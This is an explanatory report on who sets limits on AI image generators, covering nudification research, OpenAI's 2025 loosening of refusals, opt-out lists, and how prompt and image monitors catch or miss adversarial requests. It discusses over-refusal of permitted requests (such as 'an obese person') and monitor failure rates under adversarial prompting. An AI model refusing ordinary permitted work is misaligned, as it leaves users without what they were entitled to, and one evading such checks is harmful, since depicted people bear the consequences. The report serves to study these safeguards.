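# Who sets the limits on AI-generated images, and what companies do when those limits fail

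## How an image generator reaches the public and who can limit it

An image generator is a program that makes or changes a picture according to a written description or instruction, called a prompt. Generators came close to the quality of photographs around 2022, and most people now encounter them inside another product, such as a chatbot, a design tool or a social network. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, people create 4 billion pictures a week with that company's models alone.

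Each commercial image generator has a content policy, the published or internal rules on what people may use it to make. Software enforces the policy through a safety stack, a sequence of checks on the prompt, any image the user uploads and the finished picture. Much of the stack consists of classifiers, models that label text or images as allowed or disallowed. One company may set the rules, another may run the checks, and a third may host the picture on its site.

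### From a sentence to a picture

Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, set out the two methods behind most current generators.

In a diffusion model, training starts with pictures and their captions. The software compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, z₀, and mixes in random noise, ε:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

As the step number t goes up, αₜ goes down, so the noisy version contains less of the picture and more noise. The model receives this noisy version and the caption and predicts the noise, and training adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the program starts with only noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. It then expands the remaining numbers into a full picture.

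An autoregressive model builds an image in order, patch by patch, choosing each patch based on the prompt and the patches already in place. Chatbots produce text in much the same way. OpenAI's older generator, DALL-E, was a diffusion model, but the one it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025).

With either method, a model's ability to draw a swimsuit is stored in the same numbers as its ability to draw everything else, so an engineer can't simply delete one subject. Researchers have found ways to erase a concept from a finished diffusion model, and these remove some unsafe content. But Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, cite work showing that the erasure can be bypassed with adversarial prompts, which are requests written to draw out a forbidden image, often as a test. Companies therefore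 have good reason to put checks around the model as well as inside it.

### Editing a photo of a real person

To edit an image, the user supplies the image and an instruction. Zang and colleagues list the basic operations as adding an object, removing one and filling the gap, changing a colour or material, altering a pose, and swapping the background. Most of these edits are harmless. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) gave OpenAI's model a line chart and asked for a raccoon scientist studying it. The model returned the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat in front of it. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to state what should change and what must stay the same.

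Editing a photo of a person causes trouble because the edit can keep the person's face. A model can draw a named person from text alone only if it learned that person's face in training, which in practice mostly means famous people, and a company can partly prevent this by blocking a list of names. An uploaded photo supplies the face without a name, and the person in it may be a neighbour or a classmate. Changing the colour of that person's coat is also a similar operation to removing the coat.

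That last use, called nudification, means altering a photo of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. The result is one form of non-consensual intimate image, a sexual or nude picture of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for such pictures, and identified 24,105 images and videos. Users now need only one photograph of the target, compared with about twenty for an earlier technique. Non-celebrities made up 55.8 percent of the targets, compared with 4.7 percent in previous studies. Some of that increase must come from the choice of site, since a main source for the earlier studies accepted only celebrities, but the new figure does show whom users pick when nobody restricts their choice.

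Cui and colleagues also had trouble detecting edited photos. Unlike an invented scene, such a picture shows a real face and a real room and may be fake only in the part that matters, so a commercial detector of AI images classified many of them as real. A second detector, which the researchers built themselves, caught 2,363 that the first had missed, out of 15,902 images in all. They trained it on only 206 pictures, so the count is rough.

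### Provider and deployer

Every case involves a provider, which builds an image model and offers it to others, and a deployer, which puts an image model, its own or another company's, into a product for a particular audience. OpenAI is both, since it builds its image models, puts them into ChatGPT and sells other companies access through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. When Riccio and colleagues tested Microsoft's Image Creator in 2024, Microsoft was the deployer of a licensed model, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. More than two companies can be involved, because the service described in Magnific's *OpenAI GPT Image 2* is itself an API, through which a third company's app can use OpenAI's model.

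The European Union's AI Act also uses the words "provider" and "deployer", but defines them differently. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A company that builds an image app on somebody else's model and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider under the Act (specifically, a "downstream provider"), even though it has deployed the model in the ordinary sense. The Act's deployers are further down the chain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that uses AI to put a fake celebrity into an advertisement. A platform that only hosts such a picture is not a deployer.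 According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a private person who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media without earning from it is not a deployer either.

This affects how to read the Act's new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), one part of the ban covers placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures, and another covers deployers who use a system to make such images. A company whose image app has weak safeguards would have to worry about the first part, even if people outside EU law call the company a deployer. The wider sense of "deployer" is more useful for tracing who can stop an image, since the company behind an app controls it whatever the law calls the company.

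### One request, step by step

Suppose a greeting-card company builds an app on another firm's image model. Without a colleague's knowledge, a user uploads a photo of her from the office party and types "put her on a beach in a swimsuit".

The provider had its first chance to prevent this picture long before, when its staff chose the training data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of its recent models, the company filters that data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to limit explicit material. Gaps in training data can limit what a model produces. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019 that could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women. But filtering is imprecise. No provider is going to discard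 every beach photo, and Ding and colleagues cite work in which models could produce child sexual abuse material even after data filtering.

Tuning, the further training that shapes how a model responds, comes next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports the results of adversarial prompts in two modes. Before any checks removed images, 22.0 percent of those made in the ordinary mode broke the policy, compared with 6.7 percent in the "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into safe ones. The thinking mode also reasons and uses tools, so the training may not account for the whole difference. Later checks brought safe output to about 99 percent in both modes, which suggests that tuning reduced the number of images the checks had to block more than it changed what users would see.

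The card company's biggest decision is whether to accept photos at all. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes separate functions for making a picture from text and for editing one. If a card app offers only the first, its users can't upload photos of colleagues. The company could also replace the free text box with a menu of costumes. Either choice loses far more customers than a filter that refuses one request in a thousand, because some customers want the missing features.

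Account rules limit who can use an image generator. The card company can require a login, a minimum age or a payment, and it can close the accounts of users who keep trying to make prohibited images. It can also switch off a function for users in particular countries, which is called geoblocking. The provider has similar powers over the card company. For example, OpenAI may require a business to verify its identity before it can use the image models.

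The request then goes to the provider, though not always in the user's words. The reply format that OpenAI documents for developers includes a field for a revised prompt, which suggests that software can reword a request before it reaches the model. OpenAI checks the prompt first, then the uploaded photo, then the two together, and finally the generated picture. The joint check matters most in the example of the colleague on the beach. The party photo is harmless by itself, and the prompt would be harmless if the woman were imaginary. Together they put a real person into clothes she did not choose, and a system that checked them only separately could let the request through.

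A provider may also keep an opt-out list of people who have asked not to appear in a generator's pictures. The list would protect the colleague if she had heard of it and signed up beforehand, and if the software could match her face to her entry.

If a check stops the request, the user may not learn much from it. Riccio and colleagues found that Microsoft's Image Creator could respond in six ways: refuse the prompt, withhold the finished pictures, show a black screen, ask for a more specific prompt, return fewer than four pictures or blur them. Neither users nor the researchers could tell from these responses whether Microsoft or OpenAI was responsible. The researchers found DALL-E 3 the most restrictive of the five models they tested, but they reached it only through Microsoft's product, so they measured the two companies' limits combined.

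If nothing has blocked the image by this point, the user can post it to a platform, which can refuse it, label it or take it down. Providers can help platforms and viewers recognise AI-generated images by marking the files, though the marks don't block anything by themselves. OpenAI attaches metadata about an image's origin in an industry format called C2PA and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Ding and colleagues place search engines, app stores, hosting companies and payment processors beyond the platform, and any of these can make a generator or its output harder to reach.

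This chain has gaps that no single company in it can close. Several products often use the same model, so a limit on one may not apply to the others. Ding and colleagues note that when X limited the Grok chatbot's image function to paying subscribers in January 2026, free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app. The gap is wider when a provider publishes the model itself for anyone to download. A user who runs it at home needs no deployer or account, has no provider checking the prompts, and can retrain the model to undo any tuning it had. In the 4chan material, Cui and colleagues traced more than 42 percent of the images to the downloadable Stable Diffusion family and about two thirds of the videos to another open model, Wan. The limits that companies place on their own services do not affect what people make with downloaded models, except by making those services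 a less convenient alternative.

### Four kinds of failure

Limits go wrong in different ways, and a repair for one can make another worse.

Under-blocking means showing an image that the written policy forbids. In late December 2025, Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children when users asked for them, as Ding and colleagues recount. Over-blocking means refusing a request that the written policy allows. Among the prompts about physical appearance that Riccio and colleagues tried, generators most often refused "a person with severe acne" and "an obese person", neither of which is plainly against the published rules. A stricter classifier lets fewer forbidden images through but also refuses more allowed requests. Providers' own tests can miss over-blocking. For example, the safety results in OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 come entirely from prompts meant to produce forbidden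 images.

A company's own tuning can also cause wrong or offensive images. In 2024 Google's Gemini answered requests for German soldiers of the Second World War with pictures that included Black and Asian people, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Users did not have to trick the model, and a check for forbidden content would have been unlikely to block a portrait of a man in uniform.

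Finally, people may object to a feature that works as designed. Meta, for example, withdrew a feature of its Muse Image generator that involved Instagram accounts after people objected to it. In such cases the company has to decide whether to keep, change or remove the feature, because there is no faulty check to repair.

The type of failure a picture represents can depend on the policy in force at the time. If the card company's rules forbid putting real people into swimsuits without their consent, the picture of the colleague on the beach is a case of under-blocking, and an engineer can work on it. If the rules allow it, the software worked as intended, and her complaint is with whoever wrote the rules.

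## How providers write their content rules

The content policy for DALL-E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022, banned whole categories of content, including politics, public and personal health, spam, and nudity of any kind. Under a strict reading, it prohibited even a cartoon of a mayor or a poster for a vaccination clinic.

In the summer of 2024, Riccio and colleagues compared OpenAI's policy with the rules of Stability AI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe. All five companies banned harassment and hate, explicit sexual content, violence and anything "shocking", but their lists otherwise differed. Only OpenAI named politics, health or spam, and only OpenAI and Midjourney named nudity that was not explicit. Only Microsoft and Adobe named terrorism, and only Stability AI and Midjourney named defamation. Microsoft's Image Creator ran on an OpenAI model at the time, but Microsoft did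 not simply adopt OpenAI's rules. Its list left out politics and health and included privacy and risks to minors.

The researchers counted only what a company mentioned explicitly, so a blank in the comparison is weak evidence of what the company allowed. By that measure, neither OpenAI nor Midjourney had a rule on risks to minors, but this does not mean that either company allowed sexual pictures of children.

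Vague rules cause more trouble than missing ones. Riccio and colleagues point out that people in different cultures disagree about what is shocking and about when an exaggeration becomes a deception. They suspect that American puritanism shaped the rules on bodies and sex. They may be right, but their comparison covers only Western providers, so it can't show that companies elsewhere would write different rules.

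OpenAI also used to oversee individual products more closely. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when the company switched to monitoring for violations. In February 2023 it merged its rules on uses and its rules on content into one policy. A policy that covers everyone has to be general, so someone at the company still has to decide how it applies to a particular image.

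### Who writes the rules, and what they weigh

The best view of how providers write these rules comes from a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters obtained in August 2025. Dawn published the Reuters report as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Employees and contractors used them to decide which outputs were acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products.

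Much of the reported material on images consists of worked examples. Meta AI was to refuse a request for the singer Taylor Swift completely naked. If a user asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish, and the document included a sample image. For "kids fighting", it could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another. For "man disembowelling a woman", it could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not using it on her. It could also show adults, including elderly ones, being punched or kicked, as long as the picture stopped short of death or gore.

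These answers are choices that nobody could work out from a public rule against violence. Some look arbitrary, but a contractor labelling thousands of pictures needs an answer for each one. The same document allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, so approval by several departments is evidently weak protection against a bad answer. After Reuters asked about those passages, Meta removed them and called them erroneous. Commenting on the leak, Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but found that frustrating, since such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

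Other companies disclose less about who drafts their rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that "integrity and safety teams" refine its policies. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* mentions research, user feedback and consultation with experts. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are more direct, stating "We are a small team" and "Our decision making process is not a democracy".

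Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, has announced and defended some of the company's rules himself. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make election disinformation with several popular generators. According to GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics*, the group succeeded in 41 percent of its attempts overall and 65 percent of those with Midjourney. Weeks later Holz said he did not want to spend all his time policing political speech, so the company would have to "put our foot down on it a bit". When GZERO Media then asked for a picture of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands, Midjourney refused. Refusing every picture of two candidates takes a small company far less work than deciding which ones are satire.

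A provider may also restrict what users everywhere can generate to avoid offending one government and losing access to its market. Boucher, a blogger, quotes Holz's remarks on satire of Chinese politics, as reported by the *Washington Post*. "We just want to minimize drama," Holz said, adding that letting people in China use the tool was more important than letting others generate satire.

Providers write two kinds of content rules. An acceptable use policy is part of the terms customers accept, and tells them what they may do with a model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts it with a model card, a technical description that may list unsuitable uses but is not legally binding. Output guidelines tell the company's own staff what the model should and should not produce. Google publishes both. Its rules for users can depend on a person's intention, as with impersonating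 somebody "in order to deceive". Output guidelines can't rely on intention in the same way, because the only evidence available to a model is the request, the conversation and the picture.

### OpenAI's change of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model, and loosened its rules at the same time. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach that aims to prevent real-world harm. Refusing a request now requires someone to identify the harm the picture would do, whereas previously its subject could be reason enough.

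Public figures were one of four areas Jang discussed. The difficulty was that news, satire and the interests of the person in the picture overlap. A company that protects famous people must also decide who is famous enough to be protected. OpenAI preferred not to make that decision, and created an opt-out list to let anyone its models could depict "decide for themselves".

Jang's team asked whether their discomfort with "offensive" content came from personal taste or from a likely harm. The earlier model had refused to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. These refusals unintentionally implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive in itself. A year earlier, Riccio and colleagues had found that generators also refused to draw "an obese person".

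Hate symbols were harder to write a rule for. Jang acknowledged the painful history of the swastika but argued that a total ban would also remove it from teaching and serious discussion. OpenAI would therefore allow some uses and work on technical methods for recognising and refusing harmful ones. Jang wrote that the company was still "iterating" on those methods when it gave this permission.

For anyone under 18 the approach was the reverse. Whenever a decision involved younger users, OpenAI chose the stronger protection.

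Jang expected people to see these changes as OpenAI lowering its safety standards, but disagreed, citing the team's research and better technical controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed to other pressures that the post did not discuss, namely competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and political demands in the United States for AI that was "less woke". It also noted that OpenAI still blocked artists' names in prompts while allowing the styles of whole studios, a distinction that rights holders had reason to dislike. None of this shows that Jang's reasons were insincere, since a company can have both a good argument for a change and a commercial motive for its timing.

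Willison (2025) welcomed OpenAI's looser rules. He wrote that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it had felt as though San Francisco's values "were being pushed on the entire world". Riccio and colleagues had made a similar complaint, but they wanted a wider group of people to help write the rules. OpenAI instead had the same staff loosen them.

In March 2025, OpenAI changed which images millions of people could make without changing its usage policies, the document most of them would think of as the rules. The changelog for those policies has no entries between January and October of that year.

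### The unseen cost of refusing

Jang argues that people who write rules can easily picture a meme that humiliates somebody, but not the jokes, lessons and designs that users would have come up with if the software had let them, because nobody ever made those things. Critics of slow drug approval use the phrase "invisible graveyards" for patients who die waiting for a treatment. Jang finds the phrase too morbid for pictures but says the reasoning is the same. If rule-writers count every imaginable harm and overlook most of the benefits, they will refuse too much. A colleague, Jason Kwon, supplied the comparison with ships, which are safest in the harbour but are not built to stay there. Jang also objects to asking whether the world "really" needs better memes, because people then have to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case.

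It helps to write the trade-off down. Take some class of requests, and let *p* be the share that would lead to a harmful picture, *b* the average benefit of a harmless one and *h* the average harm of a harmful one. Allowing the whole class does more good than refusing it if

(1 − p) · b > p · h

Jang claims that companies set *b* too low. Better technical controls reduce *p*, because when a filter catches most of the propaganda, a smaller share of the remaining swastika images is harmful. If one request in a thousand would still end badly, refusing the whole class of requests makes sense only when a harmful picture is more than 999 times as bad as a harmless one is good. That seems unlikely for a heavier cartoon character but quite possible for a fake nude that circulates in a school. The formula can therefore support permissive rules in one area and strict ones in another, a mix similar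 to OpenAI's policy in 2025.

But the inequality adds up benefits and harms as though they fell on the same people, when often they don't. Suppose a pupil uploads a classmate's photo and asks the software to make her look heavier. The classmate is humiliated for the pupil's amusement, though she never agreed to the terms of service. She gains nothing from the 999 other people who enjoyed editing pictures of themselves. OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures a week, so even one such picture in a million would come to 4,000 a week.

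The harm to a person pictured may also be harder to notice than the harm from a refusal. A user whose request fails knows immediately and can rephrase it, complain or try a competitor, but the person in a picture may never learn that it exists. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that when Meta let users put other people's likenesses into pictures, it did not notify those people. Jang is right that some losses from refusal also go unnoticed, since people stop attempting things they expect the software to block. Yet a company that learns mainly from its users' feedback will tend to miss the harm that a permissive rule does to real private people who appear in pictures.

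The argument is therefore strongest where no identifiable person could be harmed, as with an invented character's weight or a Nazi flag in a lesson about 1936. (Hate symbols can harm a group if the filter fails, though usually no single person in the picture.) It is much weaker for photos of real people, as Jang's exception for minors hints. Jang does not explain in the post why the unseen harm of refusing should count for less below the age of 18, but the natural explanation is that the harm from an image can be severe and a child can't consent to the risk. Adults haven't consented either when somebody else uploads their photo.

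OpenAI's later guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), treated uploads differently, telling users that they could not edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. This rule covers the case of the classmate, but the software receives the same photo and the same words whether or not the person agreed. The guidance also listed "stigmatization of body types" among the things OpenAI would remove from the public feed of its video app, Sora, so part of the judgement moved from when a picture is made to when it is shown to strangers.

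### What an opt-out list can and cannot protect

An opt-out list appeals to providers mainly because they don't have to decide who counts as a public figure. It also lets users generate images of most politicians and celebrities, since most will never opt out.

People with lawyers and press officers are best placed to use the list. If OpenAI honours every request, as Jang's wording suggests, a head of government who dislikes being caricatured can opt out as easily as an actor who is tired of fake advertisements. Subjects of satire could then veto it, which is an odd result for a policy meant to increase creative freedom. If OpenAI refuses some requests, its staff are again deciding whose objections matter.

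Jang wrote that "anyone who can be depicted by our models" could opt out, but the guidance of July 2025 offered the opt-out form only to "public figures". The narrower wording makes some technical sense, because blocking a person's name does not block an uploaded photo of them. To recognise an ordinary person's face in a photo, the provider would have to store the faces of everyone who had objected and compare each upload with them, so people would have to hand over biometric data to opt out. One reader asked under Jang's post what OpenAI thought about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

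For ordinary people, the alternative is to require consent first, and companies differ widely in how strictly they do this. The weakest form relies on the user's word. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI said in March 2026 that users could upload pictures of people to make videos only after attesting that those people had consented. This may stop a thoughtless user and gives the company grounds for closing an account, but someone who intends to harass an ex-partner will falsely attest to consent.

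Meta has used a stricter rule. In 2024 it offered a function for making pictures of oneself, and under its *AI Disclosures* (2024) users promised that the photos they supplied showed nobody else. By the following year it was checking the photos. Under its AI verification terms, Meta (2025) compares them with live photos the user took during set-up, by turning both into lists of numbers that describe the face, and deletes those numbers within seconds. This makes it hard to pass off a neighbour's photo as a selfie. The check also reduces users' privacy, and it would rule out a birthday card with a friend in it unless the friend also took part.

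In July 2026, according to Axios, Meta let users of its new Muse Image model tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a picture. Account holders who objected had to opt out, and nobody told them when a picture was made. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

An opt-out of this kind does not protect people who have not heard of it. If one adult in ten knew about the setting and half of those used it, strangers could still depict 95 percent of adults, most of whom would not have made a real choice to allow it. Notifying people would help, but if a picture is meant to humiliate, a notice after the fact may come too late.

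The same weakness appears when a company waits for complaints. Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, considered a video in which AI had imitated a real person. Meta had taken the lack of a report from that person as evidence that the video showed nobody real. The Board held that AI impersonation is "non-consensual by default" and that Meta should treat it as a sign of missing consent, which would particularly help people who are not public figures. The decision concerned a posted video, but an image generator's rules could start from the same presumption.

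### The rules in force in late 2026

As of December 2026, the main providers' published rules agree on a few prohibitions and differ widely on the rest. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to its users. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and the current version is the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

Meta is difficult to compare with the others. Meta's *Other policies*, an index of rules beyond its main ones, has entries for AI disclosures and AI verification but no separate policy on what its image generator may draw. *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes the model's abilities and watermark at length but mentions no subject that the model refuses to depict. Meta's *Policies* page applies its Community Standards to AI-generated content, but those are mainly rules for what people post. Evelyn Douek, who studies platform regulation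 at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content and producing it oneself are morally and technically different questions. The leaked standards of 2025 remain the most specific evidence on Meta's generator, though Meta said it was revising them and declined to provide the new version.

Stability AI is the example here of an open-weight provider, a company that publishes its models for anyone to download. For its rules, Riccio and colleagues' comparison used the terms for a bot the company ran on the chat service Discord. Those terms covered people using Stability AI's own service, not people running a downloaded copy of a model.

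| Provider and date | Real people | Nudity | Politics | Hate symbols | Violence | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Bans "non-consensual intimate content"; no mention of other adult nudity | Bans "political campaigning" and election interference | No mention | Bans use for "terrorism or violence"; no mention of gory pictures for adults | Bans sexualising under-18s or exposing them to graphic sexual or violent content |
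| Google, December 2024 | Bans undisclosed impersonation "in order to deceive" | Bans "sexually explicit content" and non-consensual intimate imagery; no mention of other nudity | Bans deceptive claims about "democratic processes"; no mention of campaigning | No mention, but bans "hatred or hate speech" | Bans content that facilitates violence or incites it | Bans content relating to child sexual abuse or exploitation |
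| Meta's leaked standards, August 2025, from Dawn | Refuse nude pictures of a celebrity | As for real people; no other rule reported | No image rule reported | No image rule reported | Allow punches and threats; forbid death and gore | Allow a fist fight between children; forbid an impaling |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Bans "undressing or nudifying", deceptive impersonation and defamatory depictions | Bans pornographic likenesses; no mention of nudity in invented adults | No mention | No mention | Bans promoting critical harm to human life; no mention of gore | Bans "sexualizing or exploiting children" |
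| Midjourney, undated | Bans images that could "harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm" | Bans adult content, including nudity and people in showers | Bans images for campaigns or to influence an election | No mention, but bans images that people can view as racist | Bans gore, including blood and shootings | Bans content that "in any way sexualizes children" |
| Stability AI, July 2024, from Riccio and colleagues | Bans privacy violations and defamation | Bans explicit nudity; no mention of other nudity | No mention | No symbol rule recorded, but bans hate | Bans violence | Bans risks to minors |

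No provider in the table has a published rule on the swastika itself. A history teacher who wants one for a worksheet would have to guess whether it is allowed, or find Jang's post from 2025. The companies' published rules differ more clearly on politics. A volunteer who makes a poster for a local council candidate breaks OpenAI's and Midjourney's rules, but breaks Google's only if the poster misleads people about the democratic process. SpaceXSI's written rules don't cover the subject.

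OpenAI's list no longer includes the word "shocking", public health, or nudity that is not explicit. Conditions about consent, deception and harm to particular people have replaced them, which is roughly the change Jang described. The difference is partly due to the form of the document, however. Since October 2025 OpenAI has had one policy for all its products, and a policy that also has to cover medical advice and stolen passwords is unlikely to go into detail about particular kinds of image. Removing a ban also does not mean that the content is allowed. The July 2025 guidance, for instance, forbade edits of real people without consent whether or not the result could fool anyone, which is stricter than the current usage policies.

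OpenAI has applied the same thinking to its testing. In the safety document for Images 2.5, it describes moving from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to one based on outcomes. Earlier evaluations matched an output against a list of categories, while the newer ones put more weight on whether it would do real harm. OpenAI also runs additional evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors. A change like this can lower the number of recorded violations even if the model produces the same images, so test results from before and after may not be comparable.

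Google's page on its approach to Gemini similarly describes a "narrow set" of limits on output, including limits on pornography and excessively gory images, and a goal of refusing less often over time. When Google rewrote its policy for users in December 2024, it said that it was not introducing new rules or changing enforcement, but the new version added room for exceptions. Google "may" now allow otherwise forbidden content for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is large enough. A documentary maker can therefore cite the exception but has no guarantee that Google will apply it. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners, case by case.

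SpaceXSI's rules have become more detailed. In the January 2025 version, xAI told users that they were free to use the service "as you see fit" as long as they were good humans and obeyed the law. In its list of illegal uses, violating a person's privacy was followed directly by depicting people "in a pornographic manner". The August 2026 version drops "as you see fit" and explicitly bans undressing real people or altering their image to show them in "an intimate or sexual context". The new wording matters because a user might have argued that a picture of a colleague in transparent underwear was not pornography.

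Some rules also make it harder for outsiders to find out how the other rules work. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI bans adversarial prompting unless the person has its written consent or is on an official testing team. Midjourney warns that an input may be forbidden even if the software lets it through, and that it may punish users who violate only "the spirit" of the guidelines. Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney particularly hard to study because repeatedly trying prompts it considered inappropriate could have got them banned.

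## How a written rule becomes a refusal, and how often it fails

Content rules often come with conditions. Facebook, for example, has banned pictures of dead bodies with visible internal organs, except in a medical setting. A person can apply that rule with common sense, but software has to decide yes or no for each picture. In *Moderator*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to let the administrator of an image generator write rules that a machine could enforce. They started with the pattern "moderate [content] when [context] unless [exceptions]", which worked for objects but not for subtler problems such as misinformation. The exceptions made it easy to write rules that contradicted each other, and people could not always tell content from context. The researchers dropped the exceptions in their next version.

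They also compared 153 potentially problematic prompts with the rules of social platforms and the laws of several countries, and found 24 reasons to limit a picture. The reasons varied by place. China, for instance, bans content that threatens national unity, while the United States and Britain have no similar rule. A company that sells one generator worldwide will therefore be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

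The simplest way to enforce a rule is to ban a list of words, but this takes no account of context. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reported that during the 2024 European election, Midjourney refused every prompt containing "Trump", although many people share the name. A list also misses any wording its writer did not think of. A classifier trained on examples handles new wording better. OpenAI now uses a language model to judge each request against the policy, so the software can at least take a phrase like "for a medical textbook" into account.

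### Where OpenAI can stop a picture

OpenAI's September 2026 system card, or safety document, for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks on the prompt, the material that goes into the image model and the finished picture, followed by a later review of accounts. Suppose a history teacher asks for a worksheet picture of a Berlin street in 1936, with the flags that hung there at the time.

The prompt check runs before the image model receives anything, so a refusal here saves OpenAI the cost of making the picture. The check uses only words, so it can take the worksheet into account but can't confirm that it exists. It also can't examine an uploaded photo or predict how the model will draw the scene.

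A separate model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, checks the input and can interpret both text and images. If the teacher uploads a class photo and asks to put "these people" in the street, the monitor can recognise from the photo that they are children, even though the prompt doesn't say so. OpenAI trained the version for Images 2.5 to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as about the content policy, whereas its description of the earlier version mentions only the policy.

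The same monitor then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. An image model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, so a request for a crowd under the flags could come out looking like a Nazi recruitment poster. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) cites research on "harm amplification", in which a model adds harmful content that an apparently safe prompt did not ask for. Only the output check can catch this content, because it does not exist until the model has drawn the picture.

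The output check also has to cover text, since current models can put long, legible passages into a picture. Before releasing Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine test pictures such as infographics. The expert judged that in limited cases they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and tested the monitor on 772 such pictures. It called the results "comparable" to those of its text systems but gave no figures.

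Account review can reveal repeated attempts that checks on single requests might miss. If every attempt at a forbidden picture had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a user who made 69 attempts would have about even odds of succeeding at least once. OpenAI describes this review in detail only for biological misuse, where automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing patterns and the company suspends some accounts. For other subjects, it says little more than that it has expanded its monitoring.

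### How much a second check adds

OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 shows how far the checks overlap. The company used adversarial prompts to make 3,112 images in the ordinary mode. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke the policy. OpenAI then worked out which checks would have caught each of the 685.

The image check would have caught 87.3 percent of them and the prompt check 77.2 percent. Based on the published counts, both checks would have caught 469, only the image check another 129, and only the prompt check another 60. Neither would have caught the remaining 27.

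If the two checks failed independently, about 20 images would have gotten past both (685 × 0.127 × 0.228). The actual number was 27, so a request that gets past one check is a little more likely than average to get past the other. Adding a layer still helps a great deal, since 87 forbidden images would have reached users without the prompt check.

In the "thinking" mode, the same checks caught only 87.5 percent of the forbidden images, compared with 96.1 percent in the ordinary mode. The catch rate for the prompt check alone fell from 77.2 to 47.8 percent. But the share of all images that were forbidden and got through was nearly the same, at 0.84 percent compared with 0.87 percent, so the lower catch rates don't show that the thinking mode is less safe. In that mode, the model had already turned many adversarial requests into safe pictures, and those that remained were probably harder to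 recognise. A company could raise its catch rate by attaching the same checks to a model that produces forbidden images more readily, so the rate means little without the share of all images that are forbidden and reach the user.

The results also depend on the grader, which is itself software. If the grader and the monitor both miss the same kind of forbidden picture, the test will count that picture as safe, and the results won't show the error.

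### OpenAI's test of Images 2.5

OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures on every subject it tracks. An automated evaluation sorted the results by whether the user would have seen a safe picture, a forbidden picture, or no picture because the checks blocked the request.

With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent led to a forbidden picture. At that rate, someone who sent 10,000 such prompts would receive 109 forbidden pictures, compared with 164 from Images 2.0, which OpenAI used as the baseline.

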